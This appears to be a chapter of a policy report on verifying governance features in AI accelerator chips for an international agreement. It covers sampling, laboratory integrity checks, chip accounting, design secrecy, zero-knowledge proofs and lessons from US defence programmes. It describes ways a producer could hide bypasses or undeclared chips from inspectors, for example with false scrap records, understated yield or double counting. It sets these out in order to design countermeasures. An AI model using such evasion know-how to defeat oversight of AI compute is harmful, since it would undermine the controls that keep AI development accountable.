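Aarne and Petrie calculate that the one-in-1,000 sample in their flexHEG proposal would have a 63% chance of including at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000. (In a footnote, they mislabel the formula as the chance of sampling none.) The chance would be over 99.9% for 10,000 compromised devices but only about 10% for 100.

They also suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If laboratories imaged a tenth of them, the chance of imaging a device from the batch of 1,000 would fall from 63% to about 10%. The lower figure is the relevant one for a hidden bypass that only imaging can reveal.

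Aarne and Petrie also propose that inspectors check factory workers' backgrounds for links to intelligence agencies, control access to the buildings and ship components in tamper-evident packaging. Specialist teams, including intelligence agencies, would try to compromise the production process and earn rewards for succeeding. Outside researchers could obtain randomly selected devices to attack. Aarne and Petrie would publish all these procedures, since the most likely cheaters are treaty members who would know them anyway. They think even an imperfect version would make production harder to attack than the finished devices. That seems plausible for a small processor that several states oversee, but less so for an accelerator made entirely by one state.

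Both proposals would also assign the remaining chips to buyers at random. A cheating producer would then struggle to deliver altered chips to an accomplice. If 10,000 chips in a million were altered and the accomplice bought 50,000 chips, it would receive only about 500 altered ones. This protection disappears if one government controls all the buyers.

### Testing the laboratories

A laboratory might report a clean result without testing the chips, or take a bribe. Randomly dividing the chips among several laboratories limits how much a dishonest one can hide. If one of three laboratories always hid violations, the inspector would need 448 chips instead of 299 to keep a 95% chance of detection.

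The Flashbots notes suggest planting deliberately altered chips among the real ones. The organisers would commit to a secret list of the planted chips before the draw and reveal it after the laboratories had reported. If a laboratory skipped half its chips and called them clean, five planted chips would have a 97% chance of exposing it. If it skipped only one in ten, the organisers would need 29 planted chips for a 95% chance.

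Convincing planted chips are difficult to make. The producer could make them with an altered mask, but it would know which ones they were and could tell a friendly laboratory. It would also have an excuse for keeping an altered mask, and according to the notes, involving the manufacturer might create new opportunities for attack. The inspector could alter a few chips with a focused ion beam, but the tool might leave marks that reveal which chips were planted.

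A cheaper option is to use the same secretly altered layouts that help estimate test sensitivity. This wouldn't catch a laboratory that had obtained the true layout from the producer, because the laboratory could compare the two files and find the planted differences.

The workshop's participants didn't settle on a complete protocol. They couldn't decide how to handle a laboratory that flagged a chip that wasn't on the list of planted chips, since this could be a real discovery or a false accusation. They also worried that inspectors could no longer verify a partly destroyed chip's identity electronically. Inspectors could reduce this second problem by recording the chip's identity and engraving a mark on the die before delayering, then filming the work. Disputes over the result itself need a separate procedure.

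The notes also propose letting whistleblowers put down a deposit to have a particular chip examined. An employee who knew which lot was made with a false mask could then direct the laboratory to it, and the deposit would discourage frivolous requests. The laboratory should examine these chips in addition to the random sample, because a producer could otherwise arrange harmless tips to use up the laboratory's time.

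### Finding chips that never reached the list

A perfectly random draw can't select a chip that the producer didn't declare. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities at undeclared sites. The IAEA then did more to check that declarations were complete as well as correct.

For declared factories, it calculates how much material is unaccounted for:

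opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

When nuclear material comes in countable items, the difference between the records and the physical inventory should be zero. In plants that handle powders and liquids, measurement errors prevent this. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when it compares the two at a plutonium reprocessing plant. For a plant handling 8,000 kilograms of plutonium, that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

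Chips have an advantage here because inspectors can count them exactly. The records for a run of single-die accelerators might look like this:

| Record | Number | Evidence to compare with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 21,000 | Factory machine logs |
| Wafers broken or scrapped | 200 | The wafers themselves |
| Dies on the other 20,800 wafers | 1,248,000 | The agreed layout, with 60 dies per wafer |
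| Dies that failed testing | 236,000 | Tester logs and the failed dies |
| Dies lost in assembly | 12,000 | The damaged packages |
| Finished chips | 1,000,000 | The declared serial numbers |

These totals balance, but they could still hide a violation. If the 200 wafers reported as scrapped were intact, they could supply about 9,700 working dies. The producer could also understate yield, the share of dies that work. Understating it by one percentage point would hide 12,480 dies, more than the 10,000 chips that Petrie wants to guard against. The IAEA has a similar concern about nuclear material, because a state can use unverified discards to make its accounts balance.

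The producer should therefore keep every broken wafer and failed die until the inspector has counted them. If it had secretly sold 12,480 good dies, it would have to replace them with substitutes, such as blank silicon or dies from another product. Examining 56 items chosen at random from the pile of 236,000 would give a 95% chance of finding a substitute. Inspectors should also retest some of the real dies, in case the producer has labelled working ones as failures and plans to retrieve them. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

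Extra production is hard to detect by counting wafers at the start, because the producer would need only about 206 more wafers to make 10,000 accelerators at this yield. A foundry that processed 100,000 wafers a month, mostly for other products, would start that many in an hour and a half, and its purchases of blank wafers would hardly change. Logs of which masks printed which wafers are better evidence, because other products, such as phone chips, don't use an accelerator's masks.

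Other companies' records can expose a false total later in the process. If each accelerator has six memory stacks, 10,000 undeclared accelerators need 60,000 extra stacks, which the memory maker should have recorded. The inspector can also compare the number of dies the foundry shipped with the number the assembly plant received. A producer with several warehouses might move chips between them so that inspectors count the same chips twice. The IAEA guards against this kind of borrowing by inspecting several sites at the same time.

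None of these records would reveal a factory that the producer kept entirely secret. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories and some of their equipment, inspecting them at random, and relying on intelligence agencies to look for others. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider the supply chain narrow enough to monitor. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to help verify claims about chip production, since engineers and technicians may know about a hidden production line even if its output appears in no records.

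## Protecting proprietary designs during inspection

An inspector who reads the netlist, checks the masks and images every layer of a sampled accelerator learns much of what the designer's rivals would like to know. The producer may refuse to allow this, but a less thorough inspection can miss a bypass. Suppose the bypass fits in a square 0.1 millimetres wide. An accelerator die has about 80,000 such squares. An inspector who sees a random 10% of them has a 10% chance of seeing the bypass, and would have to see 95% of them to have a 95% chance.

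### What each side wants to keep secret

The designer mainly fears that somebody will copy the netlist. In a chip with 20 billion gates, a unique number for each gate takes 35 bits, so listing each gate's type and three connections takes about 14 bytes per gate, or 280 gigabytes in all. That fits on a memory card, so one dishonest analyst could smuggle out the whole design.

The foundry cares more about protecting its manufacturing process. Cross-sections reveal some of it, but a rival can already buy an accelerator and take it apart. Sharing images of a chip that anyone can buy therefore reveals less than sharing the layout file, the machine settings or the foundry's simulation of its printing process.

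A state whose armed forces use the same chips also worries that anyone who knows the design in detail can search it for flaws to exploit. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness needed to demonstrate compliance would make them less secure. They consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

The inspecting state also has secrets to protect. The properties it checks may reveal what its intelligence agencies suspect, and a cheat could use a list of the changes its laboratory missed to decide what to try. A producer might also claim commercial secrecy to keep inspectors away from a bypass of the governance feature.

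### The H20 dispute

In 2025, China and Nvidia argued publicly about a suspected backdoor in the H20, an accelerator less advanced than Nvidia's best that the company was preparing to sell in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July and told it to explain "backdoor safety risks" and submit relevant materials, as Fortune (2025) reported. The regulator gave two main reasons, according to Yicai Global's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks*. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking, and American experts had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature, but neither statement is evidence about the H20 itself.

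Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that a built-in kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and would help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt messages while letting the government decrypt them with stored keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip. Nvidia also listed independent validation among the elements of good security but didn't describe any test that a Chinese laboratory could run on an H20.

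Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. Nvidia moved further into tracking in December 2025, when it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, as Newsroom America notes. It was expanding its tracking again in late November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026).

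A mandatory off switch would make such a dispute harder to settle. An American inspector would want to confirm that the switch worked, while a Chinese inspector would want to confirm that the chip had no other off switch and that this one responded only to the agreed key. Even if the feature were open source, as Petrie and colleagues propose for flexHEG, the rest of the accelerator's design would still need protection.

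### Limiting what inspectors learn

| Arrangement | Who learns the design | What the two sides have to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party inspects and gives a verdict | The third party | Its staff and computers | Possible now |
| Inspectors work on the producer's premises | The inspectors, as far as they can remember it | The equipment in the room | Possible now |
| Inspectors image only agreed regions | The inspectors, for those regions | That nothing in the closed regions matters | Needs a chip designed for it |
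| Custodians hold a sealed copy of the design | Nobody, unless a dispute opens it | The custodians | The cryptography exists but the institution doesn't |
| A sealed machine reports match or mismatch | Nobody | The machine | Nobody appears to have built one |
| The producer proves properties of a hidden netlist | Nobody, though the proof reveals some sizes | That the netlist describes the real chip | Works on very small circuits |

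Inspection by a trusted third party needs no new technology, and the United States already accredits facilities to handle sensitive military chips. But the chip industry has had problems with trusted intermediaries. IEEE standard 1735 lets a company encrypt a design so that approved design software can use it without showing it to the customer, but the company has to trust the software's maker. *BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacks have exposed weaknesses in how commercial tools apply the standard. A rival state would also have to accept the third party's verdict without seeing the evidence. It would probably want its own nationals on the staff, and they could leak the design.

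Under managed access, the evidence stays in the producer's building. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. For a chip, inspectors could watch the delayering, study the images on a computer that never leaves the room, and take home only a list of the cells they flagged. They might remember the chip's floor plan, but not how 20 billion gates are connected.

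Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the computer used for the inspection. The inspector could bring two identical computers and let the producer choose one to take apart. They would use the other for the inspection, and the producer would keep it afterwards. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. The inspection would be slow, though, because analysts would have to work through millions of false positives in the inspection room.

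Imaging only agreed regions reveals less of the design but could miss a bypass elsewhere. A suitable chip layout could solve this. Suppose a secret array of multipliers fills a square 5 millimetres wide, and every signal entering or leaving it passes through a switch controlled by a security block at the edge. The inspector could image a strip 10 micrometres wide around the array on every layer, and the top layer above the array in case a contact there carries data. The producer could then mill away the middle before anyone saw the lower layers. The strip covers only 0.2 square millimetres, compared with 25 for the array. Whatever the array contains, it can't exchange data with the rest of the chip without a licence. This layout would require moving Petrie's scattered blocks.

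With an escrow, the producer encrypts the layout file, deposits it with a neutral body and gives the inspector a hash of it. The producer can split the decryption key so that any three of five custodians can rebuild it. If each custodian had an independent 5% chance of betraying the producer, the chance that three or more would do so would be about 0.1%. An escrow can deter cheating, because a producer that put a bypass in the file would be storing evidence against itself. But it can't help the inspector detect cheating unless the file is opened in a dispute, because until then the inspector has nothing to compare the chips with. An escrow also creates a target for thieves, which was part of Nvidia's complaint about the Clipper Chip. A stolen layout would be less dangerous than a stolen Clipper key, because Petrie's blocks store only a public key, so the file wouldn't let a thief issue licences.

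### A machine that reports only match or mismatch

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since a radiation measurement detailed enough to identify a warhead can also reveal how it works. One answer is an information barrier, a sealed box containing a computer that compares the detector's measurement with a stored one and turns on a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the box can't leak the measurement, and the inspector that nobody has rigged the green light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston warn in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make inspection systems much more complex, are hard for either side to approve, and may reduce confidence in future agreements.

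A chip version would be a box containing the microscope, the producer's layout file and software to compare the two. If the box gave one pass-or-fail verdict per chip and had no other way to send data out, a sample of 299 chips could leak at most 299 bits, even if somebody had rigged the software.

The software isn't accurate enough for this yet. A sample of 299 accelerators contains about six trillion gates. For an honest producer to have a 95% chance of passing, the machine could raise no more than one false flag per 120 trillion gates. The experiment by Puschner and colleagues raised about one per 3,000 cells. The machine couldn't simply ignore a certain number of flags, because a 200-gate bypass would disappear among the nearly seven million false ones on each chip. It could count only flags that appeared in the same place on four chips. If errors were random, the expected number of false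 flags would then be

20 billion × (1 ÷ 3,000)⁴ ≈ 0.0002

but many errors recur on every chip, and a bypass might not be on all four.

A more practical machine would also show the inspector a small image of each flagged cell, so that the inspector could dismiss flags caused by specks of dust. At the current error rate, this would reveal about 0.03% of the cells, and the producer could look at each image before releasing it.

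Both sides would still have to trust the box. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The jointly vetted data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could run the comparison, but both sides would also have to vet the microscope.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes replacing the barrier with a test that never records the secret. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the test using marbles and buckets.

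Suppose the host has two cups and wants to show that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. If each cup holds 30, the host secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in both. The total would be 100 whatever number the cups held, so the inspector learns only that they match. If the cups held 30 and 40, the host could prepare buckets of 70 and 60, but half the time the inspector would pair them the wrong way and count 90 and 110. The host's chance of getting away with this five times in a row is about 3%. (Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.)

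In the real protocol, the two cups are warheads, one that both sides accept as genuine and one under test. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead and leaves bubbles in an array of detectors. The host preloads the detectors with the negative of the expected image, so a genuine warhead brings every detector to the count it would show if nothing were in the beam. The inspector chooses which array to use with which warhead. In the team's calculations, removing material from a warhead produced clear differences, while a genuine one revealed nothing.

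Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a tabletop exercise on the idea in September 2014. Its reviewers concluded in a 2015 assessment that the two sides would have to keep much closer track of the reference warhead between inspections. They thought choosing the equipment at the last minute could be valuable in any case. In a later paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston acknowledged that a practical system had yet to be demonstrated.

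The method would have to change in several ways to work for chips. Bubbles add up on their own, but an electron microscope has an electronic detector, so someone could save the image before adding the negative. The negative would also have to line up with the chip to within a few nanometres, even though no two genuine chips look exactly alike.

Finding a reference chip that the inspector can trust is a bigger problem. An inspector has some reason to trust a warhead taken from a deployed missile, because the host relies on it to explode. But a chip with a bypass still does its ordinary work, so the host could use it for years and then offer it as the reference. Other chips with the same bypass would match the reference and pass the test.

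### Proving something about a hidden circuit

The producer could instead prove that the design has no bypass without showing the inspector the netlist. This would require a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

Take a circuit with one gate. Its output *o* is on only when the allowance is above zero (*a*) and the adder has a result (*d*). Three rules describe the gate:

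- *a* is on, or *o* is off.
- *d* is on, or *o* is off.
- *o* is on, or *a* is off, or *d* is off.

The producer wants to prove that the output *o* is never on while the allowance is zero, meaning *a* is off. If *o* were on while *a* was off, the first rule would require *o* to be off, which is a contradiction, so no input can produce that situation. Proofs about larger circuits are long chains of such steps.

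To keep the circuit secret, the producer commits to each rule, which fixes the rule without revealing it, and turns it into a polynomial. The inspector checks each step of the proof by comparing polynomials at a random point, without seeing the rules. Two different polynomials of degree *n* can agree at no more than *n* points. There are 2¹²⁸ points to choose from, so a false step has practically no chance of passing.

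In *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, Shen, Huang and Jin (2026) built a system of this kind, which proves that a secret circuit does the same thing as a public specification. A producer could try to cheat by sealing two contradictory rules, such as "*x* is on" and "*x* is off", and using the contradiction to "prove" any claim. The system therefore also checks that the hidden rules are consistent with one another and share only the circuit's inputs and outputs with the specification.

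*BlindMarket* hides the inspector's question as well. The two sides' computers exchange encrypted data and jointly run a solver, so that the producer doesn't learn the property and the inspector doesn't see the circuit. The published times for both systems are for very small circuits:

| System | Circuit | Rules | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 4-bit multiplier | 246 | 20 seconds |
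| Shen and colleagues | 5-bit multiplier | 436 | 2.7 minutes |
| Shen and colleagues | 6-bit multiplier | 683 | 24 minutes |
| Shen and colleagues | Substitution table from the AES cipher | 700 | 29 minutes |
| *BlindMarket* | JTAG controller with a password | 13,756 | 4 days |
| *BlindMarket* | Memory controller | 12,943 | 37 days |
| *BlindMarket* | The same controller, irrelevant parts removed | 458 | 5 minutes |

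Each extra bit makes the multiplier proof eight or nine times as long. If that continued, the proof for a multiplier in a common 16-bit number format, which multiplies 11-bit numbers, would take nearly three years. Shen and colleagues ran out of time or memory on larger circuits, and their method took about 2,500 times as long as an ordinary solver. The method reveals the number of gates and the length of the proof. The faster version, whose times are in the table, also reveals something about the proof's structure. The method doesn't yet handle circuits with storage elements, but Shen and colleagues suggest dividing a design into modules and checking the logic between the storage elements.

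The JTAG result is close to what an inspector would need, since the property checked was that no wrong password could open the test port. However, the check covered only four clock cycles, and the memory controller check covered only one. Removing irrelevant parts saves a huge amount of time, but the inspector has to tell the producer which signal matters, perhaps hiding it among decoy requests. *BlindMarket* also isn't suitable for a treaty in its current form, because it assumes that both sides follow the protocol, and a cheating producer could submit malformed data. Shen and colleagues designed their system to withstand a dishonest prover.

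Some properties should take much less computation to prove. One example is the rule that every route from memory to the multipliers passes through at least three security blocks. The producer could give every gate a secret score, with zero for memory and three for the multipliers. It would then prove that the score never rises along a connection, except by one point where the connection enters a switch that a block controls. A route could reach a score of three only by passing through three blocks. Each connection needs one simple check. If the producer could prove 100,000 checks a second, an accelerator's 60 billion connections would take about a week. Nobody appears to have published a proof about a circuit that large.

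### Linking the file to the chip

All these proofs are about a design file, so a producer could commit to an honest netlist, prove everything the inspector asked, and then manufacture something else. *ZK-Audit* (Rieyan and Tsoutsos, 2026) specifies a private check on whether a circuit's switching could leak secrets, which likewise excludes the effects of physical implementation.

Spot checks would provide partial evidence that a chip matches the layout its producer committed to. The producer could reveal a few random squares of the layout, and the inspector could image the same squares on a sampled chip. If the layout and the chip differed in 5% of the squares, checking 59 would give a 95% chance of finding a difference, while revealing 0.07% of the chip's area. This would expose a producer that had committed to a completely different chip, but it would have a 99.9% chance of missing a bypass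 confined to one square.

Electrical tests would reveal less of the layout. The inspector could send random scan patterns into a real chip, record the responses, and ask the producer to prove that the committed netlist gives the same responses. In *Pythia* (2020), Mouris and Tsoutsos built a system that proves how a hidden netlist responds to inputs the other side chooses. They ran it on circuits with up to 3,632 wires, using a machine with 96 virtual processor cores and 748 gigabytes of memory.

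As with any scan test, matching responses wouldn't rule out added circuits. In 2022, Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos extended the approach in *zk-Sherlock* to look for hidden gates that never switch during the tests, since these could be the trigger of a dormant trojan. Their method found the trojans they had planted in five small circuits. But it examines only the gates in the file, so it would miss a circuit that the foundry had added.

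In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could cover the images too. A microscope that both sides trusted would commit to each image as it was taken, and the producer would prove that the hidden images matched the hidden layout. Neither side would have to trust the other's computers. But images of the twenty finest layers of a 5-nanometre accelerator would contain 640 trillion pixels. Even if the producer could prove ten million pixels a second, one chip would take two years. Until proofs become much faster, some person or machine has to see both the images and the layout.

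## What US defence microelectronics programmes achieved

The US Department of Defense has spent more than two decades trying to make sure its chips contain what they should. Its task is easier than a treaty inspector's in one respect, because it controls many of the designs and can compare a chip with its layout without a rival's permission. Even so, it began by vetting the people who made its chips and did little to inspect the chips themselves.

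### Vetting people and factories

In 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) started the Trusted Foundry programme the following year, with IBM as the manufacturer.

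*Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how officials assessed the integrity of the people and processes involved in designing, making and distributing a chip. In 2006 the programme expanded to companies with older technology. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredited these companies. Companies had to obtain security clearances for their buildings and staff. By August 2014 there were 64 trusted suppliers, and 16 of them, including IBM, could fabricate chips.

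Accreditation makes sabotage less likely, but it provides no evidence about any particular chip. Participants at a workshop held by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also said that Pentagon rules required accredited suppliers for custom chips but not for commercial off-the-shelf parts. An ordinary Nvidia accelerator would count as an off-the-shelf part.

### Losing the leading edge

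The programme depended on a company that had an advanced factory in the United States and wanted the Pentagon's business. Such factories cost several billion dollars, and military orders made up only about 1% of world demand for chips, according to DARPA (2014), the Pentagon's research agency. IBM was the only US-based company that met the government's needs.

In October 2014, IBM announced plans to transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners. The sale went through in July 2015. Three months later, Mak told Congress that the Pentagon had no near-term alternative. The Pentagon's strategy had addressed malicious circuits and leaked secrets, but not the loss of its only advanced supplier.

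The Department of Defense said in its 2018 budget request that about 30% of its major acquisition programmes relied on the Trusted Foundry. By then the factory was behind commercial ones. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the factory could make chips only at 32 nanometres and above, and that the Pentagon hoped to use several leading-edge factories by 2019.

The government could not regain access to leading-edge chip manufacturing through spending alone. Department of Defense budget figures show about $53 million for DMEA's Trusted Foundry work in 2017 and $87 million requested for 2018, a small fraction of the cost of a new factory. The Pentagon stayed with GlobalFoundries and later signed a third ten-year contract, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*.

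### TRUST and its detection targets

DARPA had already begun looking for a way to check chips from factories it didn't trust. Collins (2007), in *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort*, called the Trusted Foundry an "interim measure" and warned that the Pentagon could not rely on reverse engineering to find alterations. IEEE Spectrum's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (2008) reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had been especially alarmed that no existing test could detect a compromised chip. DARPA's TRUST in Integrated Circuits programme was meant to produce such a test.

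TRUST assumed that the adversary was a state with a modern chip industry and that the design was trustworthy at some point, such as when the designer sent the layout file to the foundry. The teams looked for any later change, whether or not it seemed malicious. They counted deletions and modifications as well as additions, so the same approach could apply to a missing governance feature.

Collins argued that a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Suppose a chip has a million transistors and two of them are rogue. A test of individual transistors flags one rogue transistor and four genuine ones, so it detects 50% of the rogue transistors with a false-alarm rate of 0.0004%. A second test flags an entire faulty adder of 2,048 transistors. It catches both rogue transistors but also flags 2,046 genuine ones, a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%.

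Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008), in *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*, give the targets for the first of three one-year phases:

| What the team could not trust | Altered transistors to detect | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry | 90% | 1 per 1,000 transistors |
| The design process for a custom chip | 80% | 1 per 1,000 transistors |
| The design process for an FPGA | 90% | 1 per 1,000 transistors |

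In the first phase, each team had 480 hours of human and machine time to check a design with 100,000 transistors, about two and a half times the size of one of Petrie's security blocks. The first targets were far from what checking an AI accelerator would require. At one false alarm per 1,000 transistors, checking an H100 would produce 80 million false alarms. Later phases required teams to check more transistors in less time and with fewer errors.

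Wilt and colleagues also calculated how many planted changes a fair test needs. To show with 90% confidence that a method detects at least 90% of altered transistors, a team must find all 21 of 21 planted changes, or at least 913 of 1,000. By the same formula, the experiment by Puschner and colleagues, whose blue team found 37 of 40 altered cells, shows with 90% confidence only that the method detects more than about 84% of such changes. A treaty laboratory would need to plant more changes before it could rely on a 90% figure.

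DARPA kept the people who altered the test chips separate from those who looked for the alterations. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed the alterations, the University of Southern California supplied the chips, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory scored the results. In January 2008, three contractors each received four identical chips containing malicious circuits and had until the end of May to find them. Raytheon's contracts for the three phases came to $33.3 million, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors*. A separate contract for the test chips was worth $13 million.

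*Trust in Integrated Circuits* (Collins, 2008) describes the design process as perhaps the hardest part to check. Commercial tools are good at confirming that a design does everything in its specification, but they generally don't look for extra functions. Collins suggested comparing the results of tools from different vendors. For finished chips, the teams could take apart only one device. That device might match the layout while others from the same wafer did not, a problem Collins had listed as unsolved in 2007.

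DARPA does not appear to have published the teams' detection rates. It may have had good reason, since a list of missed changes would help an adversary. But without them, TRUST is evidence that the Pentagon knew how to measure detection, not that its contractors could detect trojans reliably. The later public experiments on real chips are better evidence for an inspector.

### IRIS and the military laboratories

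IRIS, the programme that followed TRUST, dealt with chips whose buyer has no full design to compare them with. DARPA's *IRIS Test Article Generation* (2011) describes the programme's aim as determining "unambiguously" whether somebody had maliciously modified a chip. Starting from limited specifications, researchers were supposed to work out what the chip did without destroying it, and to estimate its useful life by testing a small number of samples.

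This is much harder than comparing a chip with its layout. The researchers would have to image the transistors, work out how they connect, and then decide whether an unexpected circuit was malicious or just undocumented. DARPA's *IRIS* page describes recovering the connections as an NP-complete problem, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

The programme produced a working infrared laser microscope, which the research institute SRI International provided to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Crane, Indiana, in 2014. Engineers there were to use it to examine suspect chips, including ones that law enforcement had confiscated. DARPA said the microscope could reveal a chip's construction and the function of its circuits without destroying the chip. However, the announcement included no detection or false-alarm rates, and finding a counterfeit is often easier than finding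 a few hundred extra transistors in an otherwise genuine chip. Neighbouring gates are also hard to tell apart with infrared light, which limits what such a microscope could do on a current accelerator.

Crane also belongs to the Joint Federated Assurance Center, a network of Pentagon laboratories and specialists that helps weapons programmes check hardware and software. Programme managers can send a suspicious chip to the network instead of building a new laboratory. The Department of Defense put Crane in charge of the daily work on its long-term chip strategy and included the network's laboratories among those that would carry it out.

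Officials also wanted more control over manufacturing. A National Academies workshop report describes plans, starting in fiscal year 2017, for a trusted domestic mask supplier and better laboratories for evaluating chips. With trusted masks, the Pentagon could use a commercial foundry and still know that the mask patterns were correct, but it would also have to confirm that the foundry used only those masks. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Foundry* (2017) budget document proposed judging the mask project by the number of masks, programmes and process sizes it supported. Those figures would measure how widely the masks were used, but not how well they prevented tampering.

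### Collecting evidence at every stage

The Pentagon then moved towards what it calls microelectronics quantifiable assurance, which aims to use commercial factories without assuming that any of them is trustworthy. Engineers collect evidence throughout the work, including design checks, factory measurements, inspections of finished silicon and electrical tests. They estimate how much protection this evidence provides against particular attacks.

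Several checks may miss the same change, so Wilt and colleagues proposed combining the evidence with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that represents how the results depend on one another. But someone still has to measure how often the checks fail together, which requires testing them on deliberately planted changes.

Congress ordered a review of the new approach. Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) reports that the Air Force published the results in August 2023, after consulting 27 experts. The panel kept the Trusted Foundry as one of its three main strategies because it protects classified information. Measuring a finished chip can't protect that information, since a foundry may already have copied the design.

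The most detailed public guidance concerns FPGAs, which military systems use widely. Collins noted in 2008 that these chips can contain functions that the vendor doesn't reveal, and that buyers had no way to verify the configuration file independently of the vendor. In December 2022, the NSA's laboratory in the Joint Federated Assurance Center began publishing guidance with three levels of assurance. The required level depends on how much a failure or subversion of the whole system would harm the nation, and on how important the chip is to that system. The guidance covers threats such as altered design software and a substituted configuration file. Higher levels call for stronger protection, but the levels don't measure the probability that a chip is free of trojans.

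The National Academies found that by 2024 the Pentagon had two useful approaches, the Trusted Foundry and quantifiable assurance, but still lacked a comprehensive one. They also reported that leading chip companies sometimes avoid defence work.

### New factories in 2025 and 2026

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for a Commerce Department programme to support semiconductor factories and equipment in the United States, according to GAO. It also gave the Pentagon $2 billion over five years, mainly for regional centres that turn laboratory research into prototypes.

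The clearest attempt to regain leading-edge production for defence is the Secure Enclave programme, under which the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion in September 2024. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, partly in exchange for money from that award. The programme gives the Pentagon a possible domestic source of advanced chips, but again leaves it relying heavily on one company. TSMC has also begun advanced production in Arizona. Inspections and legal orders are easier when a factory is in the US, but its location doesn't show what its chips contain.

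Research support has been less stable. GAO reported in 2026 that the Commerce Department had cancelled the award for its semiconductor research centre in 2025 and had cancelled or paused awards for advanced packaging. GAO also found that the plan to re-establish the centre was not detailed enough. In November 2025, the Pentagon cut its list of critical technology areas from fourteen to six and no longer listed microelectronics as a separate area.

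### What a regulator or treaty body could reuse

The Pentagon's position differs from a treaty inspector's in several ways:

| | Pentagon buying a custom chip | Inspector checking AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The Pentagon or its contractor controls it | The producer controls it and may want to hide it |
| Supplier | Has agreed to cooperate | May be the suspected cheat |
| Production run | Usually small | May exceed a million chips |
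| Main concern | An unwanted addition | A missing feature or an added bypass |
| Secrets | Keep the Pentagon's design from outsiders | Keep the producer's design from the inspector |

Accreditation would be of little use between rival states. If Chinese authorities cleared the staff of a Chinese foundry, an American inspector would learn only that China trusted them. Accreditation could be more useful to a domestic regulator, which might require clearances for the people who handle masks or set fuses, but the United States can't easily impose that system on workers in Taiwan. A treaty could rely more on whistleblowing, which Baker and colleagues consider relatively ready to use. Its value depends, though, on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

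A regulator has more power over producers than the Pentagon does as a customer. It can ban the sale of uninspected chips, whereas the Pentagon accounts for too little demand to change how a large foundry works. The IBM sale shows why the law should apply its requirements to every covered chip, whoever makes it. Rules that depended on one approved factory could fail if that factory changed hands or fell behind.

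Destructive sampling is also more practical for large production runs, because the required sample barely grows with the size of the run. To check a run of 1,000 chips for a 1% share of altered ones, the Pentagon would have to destroy about a quarter of the run, and it might have no commercial source for replacements.

The Pentagon's focus on added circuitry is still relevant to checking for a required feature. Licence tests can expose a missing security block fairly easily, so an inspector will need the most help detecting an added bypass. But TRUST's comparison works only if it starts from a trusted design, which a treaty inspector may not have.

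Wilt and colleagues also said that past good performance is not a reason to trust a producer, because an adversary may leave one design alone and alter the next. A treaty body should therefore inspect every production run, even when the producer has a clean record.

TRUST used separate teams to hide changes, find them and score the results, an arrangement that would suit a treaty laboratory well. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programmes and adversarial testing, perhaps through a contest run by NIST, and name DARPA as a possible funder of research. A trial with real altered accelerators would be expensive because the altered chips would need their own masks. The laboratory could run most trials with altered layout files and fabricate chips only for changes that a file can't reproduce, such as different doping.

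## Resolving suspicious results and costing a complete inspection

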